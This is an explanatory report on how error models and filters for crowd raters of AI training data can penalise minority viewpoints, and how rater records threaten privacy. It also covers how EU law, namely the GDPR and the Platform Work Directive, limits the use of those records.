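HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so the researchers used each label's position in the record instead. They treated all the first labels as coming from one rater, all the second labels as coming from another, and so on up to the sixth. If the positions are arbitrary, this destroys the information the method needs. For example, if one rater is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each is equally likely to come first, both positions will appear 75% reliable.

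The estimated reliabilities of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the positions also differed in how generous their scores were. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions carry information about how people labelled. But the later positions may exist only for pairs that received extra labels. If so, a low reliability estimate could reflect the pairs rather than the people who labelled them.

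RGPO improved the results about as consistently on HelpSteer2 as on MultiPref, where the rater IDs are real. The researchers conclude that the method can work without full metadata. But the result could also mean that most of the gain comes from handling disagreement more cautiously and little from knowing who disagreed. Shuffling the rater IDs on MultiPref and training again would help distinguish between these explanations.

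## When is a flagged error a legitimate disagreement, and who bears the cost?

An error model learns from labels that someone has already counted as wrong. If they were counted as wrong because they differed from the majority's answer, or from gold items that one group wrote, a rater who notices something the others miss gets a bad record. The correction gives less weight to that rater's later labels. If the rater is right, or the question has no single right answer, this removes good information from the dataset, and the rater can lose pay or work.

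### A slur that two of ten raters recognise

Suppose ten raters judge whether comments are offensive. In the first round, all ten label the same 100 comments. Twenty of these contain a word that two raters know as a slur against their own community, and those two always label these comments "offensive". The other eight don't recognise the slur and always label them "not offensive". On the remaining 80 comments, all ten raters apply the same standards, and each mislabels 5% through carelessness.

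The organisation treats the majority label as correct. Each of the eight raters then has four errors, a rate of 4%, while the other two each have four careless errors plus 20 for the slur, a rate of 24%. If the word is offensive, the true rates are reversed.

In the second round, the organisation saves money by sending each of 100 similar comments to three randomly chosen raters. It combines their labels by Bayes' rule, using the error rates from the first round. Suppose both minority raters label a comment with the slur "offensive" and one majority rater labels it "not offensive". A simple vote would give "offensive". But each minority rater's label multiplies the odds of "offensive" by 0.76/0.24 = 3.2, while the majority rater's label divides them by 0.96/0.04 = 24. Starting from even odds, the probability of "offensive" is 29%, so the correction overturns the vote.

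The organisation then estimates new error rates from the second round, treating its corrected labels as true.

| Error rate | Each majority rater | Each minority rater |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, if the slur is offensive | 24% | 4% |
| Estimate after round one | 4% | 24% |
| Estimate after round two, if all votes count equally | 4% | 19% |
| Estimate after round two, with the correction | 4% | 25% |

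With equal votes, the two minority raters would sometimes win and their records would improve, but the correction prevents this. Their estimated error rate rises slightly, because one majority rater now outweighs both of them even on ordinary comments that the majority rater mislabeled. A full confusion matrix would not help, because it would record that the two raters call harmless comments offensive. Gold items written by people who don't know the slur would not help either.

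Filters that remove whole raters have a similar problem. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. The first has judgments of harmful language from 123 raters, including 19 spammers. The second has survey answers from 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers. Two of the filters classified raters better than removing nobody would have on the first dataset, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, but none did on the second. Removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average.

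The filters did badly partly because they were designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. In the slur example, suppose the majority considers only 10 of the first 100 comments offensive. Someone who clicks "not offensive" every time without reading has an error rate of 10%, less than half the rate of the two raters who recognise the slur.

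### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

Some questions have right answers, and sincere disagreement does not change them. If two raters in ten believe a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, a medical assistant should not learn their view. Raters also make mistakes on subjective tasks, by misreading or clicking carelessly. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) argue in *NUTMEG* that models trained on every raw label probably give these mistakes too much weight.

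Sincere views can also be prejudiced, so a dataset that keeps all disagreement will keep some prejudiced judgments. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more conservative raters (−0.44). Race itself mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, found the same pattern for racist beliefs. More conservative raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

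Majority voting keeps whichever view is most common among the raters, even if that view is prejudiced, and a model can then apply it to everyone. Sap and colleagues found that PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, rated anti-Black posts more like the raters who scored high for racist beliefs.

The outvoted raters may also know more than the majority. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites interviews about labelling aggression in gang-related tweets, in which raters from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and reached different judgments from graduate students. The paper also points out that majority labels can contradict each other even when every rater is consistent. If different people rate two posts containing the same phrase, one post can be labelled as hate speech and the other not. A model trained on the majority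 labels has to treat that difference as if it came from the text.

### What are the raters there to do?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate AI answers. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

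| Role | What counts as an error | Are agreement checks and gold items suitable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A label the designers would reject | Yes | Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about a fact | A false label | Yes, if the writers of the gold items know the fact | Whether a medication dose is right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A label that misreports those views | No | Whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music |
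| Authority | A label that does not express the rater's decision | No | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer |

On this account, the label for the slur should record a community's views. If the ten raters are a fair sample, the best label is "20% find this offensive", and it is a mistake to count the two raters' answers as errors, whatever anyone else thinks of the word. If the label should instead record whether the word harms people, the organisation would have reason to give the two raters more weight than the others, because, as Coyne notes, often only people in the right position can foresee a harm.

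An organisation can also decide that its raters should apply its standards. OpenAI's researchers did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and said openly that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When raters have this role, the organisation can legitimately overrule the two raters, but the verdict is then its own judgment. Coyne objects when a developer selects raters for agreement and then presents their labels as independent judgment, because this makes the developer seem less responsible than it is.

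An organisation that follows the advice to avoid agreement checks and gold items may miss spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of raters in the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used. A survey of a community's views should exclude spammers, so the organisation still needs checks that do not depend on opinion, such as asking the rater to select a particular answer.

### Answers with no view behind them

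A rater may also give an answer without having a view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that one person gave to pairs of very similar items in PRISM or in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, the maximum harm score, then rated a reworded version at 0.

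Keeping every label would treat these answers as minority opinions. Consistency checks can identify such answers, but the two raters in the slur example would pass the checks because they mark the word offensive every time.

Filtering by consistency can favour one side of a disagreement, though. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that unstable answers distort the data, but the filter could also be removing a more permissive point of view. They leave open whether such filtering improves a trained model. They also found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so an organisation has no good reason to screen for it by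 background.

### Testing whether a task has one right answer

Chew and colleagues propose using raters' verdicts on each other's labels and explanations to find out which kind of task an organisation has. If the verdicts vary mostly from item to item, the raters are probably aiming at the same answer and finding some items hard. If certain pairs of raters consistently accept each other's reasoning, the task may have several coherent interpretations.

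On their sentence-inference items, the variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between the raters acting as judges and 0.23 between pairs. They conclude that the task has several readings. The result looks mixed to an outsider, because items varied four times as much as pairs did and two raters can accept each other's reasoning when they share a bad habit. Their stronger evidence is that labels on ambiguous items differed from the consensus far more often than other labels did, but the odds that the rater later rejected them were only about two-thirds as high. Raters who disagreed with the consensus on these items mostly stood by their answers.

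### Modelling raters separately

A model can predict each rater's label instead of deciding whose label is right. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a language model with shared layers and a separate output layer for each rater. In the slur example, such a model would have ten outputs, two of which would be "offensive". A vote among the outputs would still give "not offensive", but the organisation could see the split and send the comment to a moderator.

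Disagreement among a model's outputs for a post can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs labeled "hateful". Across 27,665 social media posts, this measure averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. A two-to-eight split gives 0.16, close to the average for mismatches, so it would be a reasonable case for review.

A model with a separate output for each rater also predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3. That dataset had 18 raters with about 4,800 labels each. On a dataset of emotions with 82 raters, the method did better on only two of six emotions. Some raters had never used a given emotion label in the training data, so their outputs had no examples of it to learn from. With only the 53 raters who had given more than 1,000 labels,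 the method did better on four emotions, though the differences were small. It therefore works worst for raters who have given few labels, even though it is meant to preserve individual views.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose whose views count. Its model predicts each rater's toxicity score for a comment, and the developer picks a jury of 12, for example by race, gender and politics. The table shows the model's average error in predicting individual scores, which range from 0 to 4.

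| Model | All raters | Black raters | Asian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one score per comment | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| Jury model | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The standard model was least accurate for Black raters, so people who share their views would presumably be worst served by a product built on it. When online moderators designed their own juries, 14% of classifications changed. Someone still has to choose whose judgment counts, though a jury makes that choice visible.

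Background alone is a weak guide to an individual's views. A version of the jury model given raters' backgrounds but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from identifying the individual rater. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for large language models trained on five datasets. The models could not reproduce people's ratings from demographics alone and learned mainly from examples of each person's earlier ratings. All the raters were in the United States.

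Another option is to group raters by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a model with one output for each cluster of raters who tend to agree, and reports better results than majority voting or one model per rater. Clustering also lets raters with few labels benefit from the labels of similar raters.

Ivey and colleagues' method estimates a correct answer for each group of raters and a rate of careless answers for each rater, so a label counts against a rater only if it differs from their own group's answer. In simulations with 80% majority and 20% minority raters, its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

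This works only if enough minority raters see each item. When they were 30% of the raters, five labels per item recovered 92% of the minority's answers. When they were 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to match that. With five labels per item and a tenth of raters in the minority, no minority rater sees 59% of the items (0.9⁵ = 0.59). On real data, the method improved predictions of how groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers think people disagreed about offensiveness for individual reasons that demographic groups do not capture.

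### Penalties by proxy

An error model can disadvantage a group even if group membership is not one of its inputs. A feature such as time on task acts as a proxy for membership if it differs between groups for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

A rater reading in a second language might take 15 seconds over a plain comment and 40 over one full of slang. Adjusting for the rater's usual pace does not solve this, because the times for slang comments still look unusually long even though the rater was being careful. A disabled rater who uses a screen reader may have long and irregular times that don't reflect their judgment. New raters have no usual pace yet, so the model has to compare them with everyone else.

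A model can catch errors equally well in two equally accurate groups of raters and still flag many more correct labels from one group. Suppose first-language and second-language readers each give 1,000 labels, 100 of which are wrong. The model flags 60 of the wrong labels in each group, but it also flags 45 correct labels from first-language readers and 180, four times as many, from second-language readers. These figures are invented, and an organisation would have to measure the gap among its own raters.

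Using tenure in the error model can keep newcomers out in a similar way. Suppose the model starts newcomers at 4 errors in 20 imaginary gold items and experienced raters at 2 in 20, because newcomers have made more errors in the past. Work goes only to raters with an estimated error rate below 10%. If a newcomer and an experienced rater each answer ten real gold items correctly, the newcomer's estimated error rate is 13% and the experienced rater's is 7%. The newcomer needs 21 correct answers in a row to qualify, while the experienced rater needs one. If gold items appear only in paid work, the newcomer never gets to answer them and so can never qualify.

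More is at stake when scores decide pay or access to work, as in Harvey and colleagues' example, where raters went unpaid because of low agreement. In the slur example, a platform that required 80% agreement would drop the two minority raters after the first round, when they are at 76%, leaving no one who recognises the slur. If the two knew the rule, they could keep their jobs by marking the word "not offensive", and the data would show unanimous agreement.

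Using error scores only to weight labels would protect raters' incomes, but the organisation would keep paying some people who click at random. It could still dismiss raters who fail checks that don't depend on opinion.

### Remedies and their limits

If several groups write the gold items, people who know the slur can correct its label or remove it from the test. Removing it would leave all ten raters with a 5% error rate, so their votes would count equally and the two-to-one vote in the second round would stand. But removing it wouldn't change the eight-to-two vote. Items that every group agrees on are also mostly easy, so a test made only of them would measure little more than whether a rater is paying attention. If the slur stays in the test, someone has to decide which group's answer is correct.

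Checking the error model by group can reveal proxy penalties, provided the organisation counts the correct labels the model flags in each group as well as the errors it catches. This requires trustworthy answers for a sample of items, and information about language or disability that raters may not want to give. Small groups are also hard to check, because with 50 correct labels, a true flagging rate of 10% could easily be measured as 4% or 16%.

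Confining correction to factual tasks would avoid the worst cases, but many tasks mix facts and opinions, such as whether a comment contains a certain word and whether it is offensive. Coyne recommends splitting such tasks into separate questions and treating each according to the raters' role, which costs more. An organisation could then correct the factual answers and record the range of opinions. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions when labels depend on personal values. For example, raters could be asked whether a comment breaks a written rule instead of whether it is offensive. Their answers would be easier to check, but whoever wrote the rule would be making the decision.

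Appeals can catch mistakes that the other remedies miss. A reviewer who saw that two raters had "failed" on the same 20 comments could ask them why and learn about the slur. Contesting single labels is rarely worth anyone's time. The CIFAR-10H raters, for instance, earned less than a cent per image. It makes more sense to let raters challenge their overall score and see the labels that lowered it, although the organisation would have to replace the gold items this reveals. Raters may not appeal if the person who hears the appeal decides who gets work, so someone else should hear it, preferably with a reviewer from the rater's own community.

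## What do rater records reveal, and what limits apply to their use?

A rater can challenge a low score only if the organisation has kept the labels, times and test results behind it. These records can also show when the rater works, when they slow down, what they believe and sometimes who they are. Replacing names with codes doesn't prevent this, because a code still links everything one person did. European law limits what platforms may do with such records, but most EU countries have not yet adopted the newest rules.

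### What a log reveals

A log may contain a rater's ID, each label they gave, when they submitted it, how long it took, and which gold items they failed. The submission times show the rater's working hours. Someone who never works between Friday evening and Saturday evening may be observing the Jewish Sabbath, and someone who starts at 9 p.m. may have another job or small children. Abdulmumin and colleagues had timestamps from only three students but could still suggest that coursework deadlines had delayed the students' labelling.

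A rater's speed and error rate are hard to interpret. A rater who slows down over several months may be ill, bored, using a worse computer or getting harder items. An employer who guesses that the rater is ill could act on that guess without checking it.

On subjective tasks, the labels also reveal opinions. The two raters who recognised the slur in the earlier example probably belong to the community it targets, and anyone with the log could infer that. Sap and colleagues found a link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, so a person's ratings can be used to make a rough estimate of their beliefs.

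Public datasets can contain very detailed records of their raters. For dopanim, Herde and colleagues recorded when the student raters worked, how long they took and how they answered a questionnaire. A fellow student who remembered who attended which tutorial might recognise someone's record. That would do little harm because the labels are about animals, but the same detail would be much more sensitive if the students had been judging political comments.

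### From an ID to a name

Mechanical Turk identifies each worker by a string of 14 letters and numbers, which researchers long treated as anonymous. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) showed that the string could reveal who a worker was, because Amazon used the same one for everything a person did on its sites. Searching the web for a worker's ID often turned up their product reviews and wish lists, and often their name and photograph too, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). About half of workers had public profiles, according to a news article from the time, *Amazon mechanical turk users study finds half have public profiles*.

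If a researcher had published a dataset with the original worker IDs, a web search could connect a person's name to every answer they had given. In *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, an announcement to other researchers, Lease (2013) advised against posting worker IDs online and noted that workers had explicitly asked for this too. The advice came too late for datasets that people had already downloaded. Amazon's staff told Lease that they were unlikely to break the link between IDs and names and would probably teach workers about it instead.

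An ID that appears nowhere else is safer, but the set of items a rater labelled can still identify them. Each CIFAR-10H rater labelled 200 of the 10,000 photographs, or 2%. Suppose the researchers assigned photographs at random, and an outsider knows some that a particular rater labelled, perhaps from screenshots the rater posted on a forum. One known photograph narrows the 2,571 raters to about 51 candidates. Two narrow them to the rater and about one other person. With three, the rater is the only match about 98% of the time, because the expected number of other matches is 2,570 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.02. The outsider can then read the rater's other 197 labels.

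### Does hashing solve the problem?

A *hash function* turns an ID into a scrambled, fixed-length string that nobody can practically reverse. Wang and colleagues write that hashed IDs "work equally well" in Pi-DUAL, their method for separating right labels from wrong ones. They see no serious risk of revealing identities if organisations follow proper anonymisation protocols.

Hashing rater IDs almost certainly leaves them just as useful for correcting labels. A network treats each ID as an arbitrary category, so changing "rater 17" to "f3a9" keeps the same labels grouped together. But this grouping also exposes the rater. In the CIFAR-10H example, three known photographs would still be enough to single out one record after the IDs were hashed.

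A plain hash may not hide the original ID. An attacker with a list of possible IDs can hash each one and look for matches. Mechanical Turk had about 500,000 workers in 2013, and an ordinary computer can hash that many IDs in about a second. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as does giving each rater a random code and storing the table of codes and names elsewhere. The organisation should also use different codes in each dataset it releases, or anyone could match raters across the datasets.

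Commercial tools have the same limitation. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a feature that replaces the IDs in a study's data file with encrypted ones. Researchers can still use the encrypted IDs to exclude, group or pay particular workers, because each ID refers to the same person. Hashing is worth doing, but Wang and colleagues' confidence depends mostly on the other protections, which they mention but don't describe.

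### Which details are worth keeping?

The metadata most useful for finding wrong labels often reveals the most about individual raters. Pi-DUAL gained far more from CIFAR-10H's per-label metadata than from CIFAR-10N's batch averages. Averages hide individual answers, which protects raters but makes wrong labels harder to find.

Some details in rater records reveal a lot about the raters but do little to help correct labels. On CIFAR-10H, Pi-DUAL needed the rater IDs but did no worse without the times. Even an error model that uses time on task needs only the number of seconds, not the date and hour. The organisation can subtract the time the item appeared from the time the rater answered, then delete both.

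A team correcting labels may need to keep them in order to find out when a rater's work got worse. To study tiredness, it could record how long the rater had been working in a session when they gave each label. Neither purpose requires recording the day or time the rater worked.

### Comparing the protections

Each of the following protections gives up some information in exchange for privacy, except restricted access, which relies on keeping people out.

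| Protection | What it keeps | What it loses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rater IDs every week | Patterns within a week | Long records of errors | Labelling habits may link the weeks |
| Coarse time bands | Very quick and very slow answers | Small differences in speed | The ID still links all the labels |
| Storing an error probability and deleting the log | A weight for each label | Evidence for audits and appeals | Exact probabilities can act as IDs |
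| Restricted access | Everything | Checks and reuse by outsiders | Misuse by insiders, and breaches |
| Differential privacy for raters | Averages over many raters | Individual records | Depends on how much noise is added |

Changing raters' IDs makes estimates of their error rates less accurate. Suppose a rater has a true error rate of 25% and answers 20 gold items a week. If every new ID starts with 2 errors in 20 imaginary items, as in the earlier example of shrinkage, five errors in the first week give an estimate of 7/40, or 17.5%. After ten weeks under one ID, 50 errors in 200 items would give 52/220, or 23.6%. With a new ID each week, the estimate restarts each time and stays too low. The organisation could attach a rough grade to each new ID, such as "10% to 20% errors", because an exact figure would make it easy to match the old ID to the new one.

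Time bands also need adjusting for each rater's usual pace, or they will mostly describe the person and say little about the answer.

Deleting the log is a stronger measure. The organisation runs its error model, stores a figure such as "12% likely to be wrong" beside each label, and deletes the IDs and times. It should round the probabilities to a few levels, because if all of Ana's labels have a probability of 12.37% and nobody else's do, that number works as an ID. After the deletion, the organisation can still down-weight doubtful labels, but it can no longer use TRAM or Pi-DUAL with real metadata, refit the model when a gold item turns out to be wrong, or check whether the model flags some groups of raters unfairly. It would therefore make sense to wait until audits and appeals are over before deleting anything.

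Restricted access suits organisations that need the full log, for example to recheck a failing rater's recent work. It does not protect raters from the people who have access, who may include the managers deciding their pay. Some organisations could avoid collecting IDs, since a few methods work without them, such as Echenique and colleagues' use of response times in preference data.

### Differential privacy for raters

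*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two logs that are identical except for the records of one rater. A randomised calculation M satisfies differential privacy at the level of the rater if, for every such pair of logs and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, replacing all of Ana's records with someone else's multiplies the probability of any result by at most about 1.11, so someone who sees the result learns very little about Ana.

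A privacy guarantee at the level of the rater is stronger than one that compares logs differing in only one label. Under the weaker guarantee, the bound for the whole record of a rater who has given 2,600 labels is 2,600ε, which is useless unless ε is tiny.

Organisations usually meet the condition by adding random noise. Suppose an organisation wants to publish the average error rate of n raters. Changing one rater's records can move this average by at most 1/n, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/(nε) meets the condition. With ε = 1 and 20 raters, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which could easily hide an average error rate of 10%. With 2,571 raters, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06 points, which would hardly matter.

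Differential privacy suits large platforms much better than small teams. An organisation can't use it to publish an accurate table of each rater's error rate, because each entry would depend heavily on one person's records. It could use individual records during training and add enough noise that the finished model is differentially private. This would protect raters from the people who use the model, but not from the organisation that holds the log.

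### Publishing each rater's labels

Researchers have good reason to publish individual labels, because majority labels can hide how much raters disagree. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well raters agreed with the majority label in three datasets. In one, labeled for emotions, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust.

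The paper describes four levels of detail that a dataset can include:

1. one combined label per item
2. the share of raters who chose each label
3. each rater's labels, under an anonymous ID
4. each rater's labels and facts about their background

The researchers urge developers to publish individual raters' labels, preferably anonymously, and to add background information when they can do so responsibly.

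Their own data shows why the last step is risky. One of the datasets has 1,481 raters, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander raters, two Middle Eastern raters and one non-binary rater. The researchers left these groups out of their analysis because they were too small. Anyone who knew that a particular non-binary person had taken part could use the background data to find all of that person's answers. The average rater gave about 40. Merging small groups into "other" would protect these people, but it would also hide the minority views that publishing the labels was meant to preserve.

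*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting how people labelled a dataset, recommends that developers take extra care not to make raters identifiable when publishing background information about them. It also suggests telling raters, before they accept the work, how the organisation will store and publish their data, and includes a question about whether they can withdraw it later. If the organisation protects anonymity by destroying the table that links codes to names, withdrawal becomes impossible because it can no longer tell which labels belong to whom.

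### Weighting a label and managing a person

An organisation can use raters' error rates to weight their labels or to decide who gets work and pay. The second use has much higher stakes for the raters.

On Mechanical Turk, the customers who post tasks are called requesters. If a requester rejects a worker's submission, the worker gets no pay and their approval rate falls. Other requesters often use this rate to decide who may take their tasks, as *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (2017) explains. One requester's judgment can therefore prevent a worker from taking other requesters' tasks.

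*CrowdWorkSheets* cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid for it, and notes that unclear instructions often cause rejections. Some platforms let requesters use the labels they refuse to pay for. The paper also cites reports that Mechanical Turk workers had their accounts suspended after criticising Amazon.

Keeping label weighting separate from rater management would help. The team training the model could receive weights under random codes instead of rater names, while the team managing raters could see only attention checks and gold items that the raters can inspect. The two uses also need different deletion rules. Once a label has its weight, the organisation may have little need for the log, but if it suspends a rater, it has to keep the evidence long enough for the rater to contest the decision.

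### Rater records under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A rater's times, labels and error rate are personal data if the organisation can connect them to the rater. Replacing the rater's name with a hash does not change this while the organisation can still match the hash to the name.

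The regulation also requires organisations to specify their purposes when they collect personal data, and restricts later uses that are incompatible with those purposes, with some allowance for research and statistics. An organisation that told raters it was timing them to improve its labels would probably need a new justification before using the times to dismiss anyone.

A ticked consent box is a weak justification for processing raters' data. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), points out that people who work through platforms often can't refuse consent without putting their work at risk. Platforms therefore should not rely on consent to process their data.

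The GDPR has further rules for significant decisions made entirely by software. The person affected has at least the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in. Automatically closing a rater's account would probably count as such a decision, but lowering the weight of one label probably would not, because it has no direct effect on the rater.

### The Platform Work Directive

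This directive covers online work as well as the delivery riders and taxi drivers that most reporting on it is about. Its introduction mentions platforms that split work into small computer tasks "such as tagging", which describes labelling well. The directive covers platforms that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, provide their service at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

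The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It covers a rater in Spain who works for an American platform, but not a rater in Kenya who works for a Spanish one. Its protections for personal data also apply to self-employed raters, and countries must protect people hired through subcontractors as well as those hired directly. The directive doesn't cover projects that organise volunteers, and it probably doesn't cover a university that employs 20 student assistants itself, as in dopanim.

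An error model built from gold items and response times fits the directive's definition of an automated monitoring system, because it evaluates people's work electronically. If the platform uses the model to assign tasks or set pay, the model is also an automated decision-making system. The platform then has to tell raters, by their first working day, what data the system uses, which factors matter most and how their behaviour affects decisions. This could make response-time checks easier to evade, but it also lets honest raters find out why they are losing work.

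Some uses of data are banned outright. Platforms may not:

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state
- collect data while the person is not working or offering to work
- process private conversations
- use data to infer traits such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, disability or health
- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's

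Several of these bans could directly affect the methods this report covers, but their reach is uncertain. The list does not mention tiredness, so it is unclear whether a platform may infer from slowing answers that a rater is exhausted. Estimating the chance that a label is wrong, without guessing at the reason, looks safer. Grouping raters by how they judge political comments could amount to inferring their opinions, even if nobody names the groups. The directive mentions keystrokes as a possible source of biometric data, but checking whether a rater typed or pasted an answer differs from searching a database to find out who is typing.

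A human must make any decision to suspend a rater or close their account. The platform must give written reasons for that decision, or for refusing payment, by the day the decision takes effect. If the rater asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It would struggle to give a proper answer if it had already deleted the relevant log.

Raters can also ask for a copy of the data their work has generated, including ratings, and have it sent to another platform. This could keep experienced raters from being treated as newcomers, who are assumed to make more errors. A bad record is transferred only if the rater requests it, but a new platform might become suspicious of anyone who declines to provide a record.

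### Which countries have adopted the rules?

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reports that four countries met the deadline. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét szolgáló uniós előírásoknak*.

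On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Czech Republic had a draft by August, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

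The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a rater generally can't enforce it against a private platform until it is part of national law. The GDPR applies directly, so raters in all 27 EU countries can already ask what data a platform holds about them and contest a fully automated decision to cut them off. In most of those countries, though, they can't yet insist that a human make that decision.
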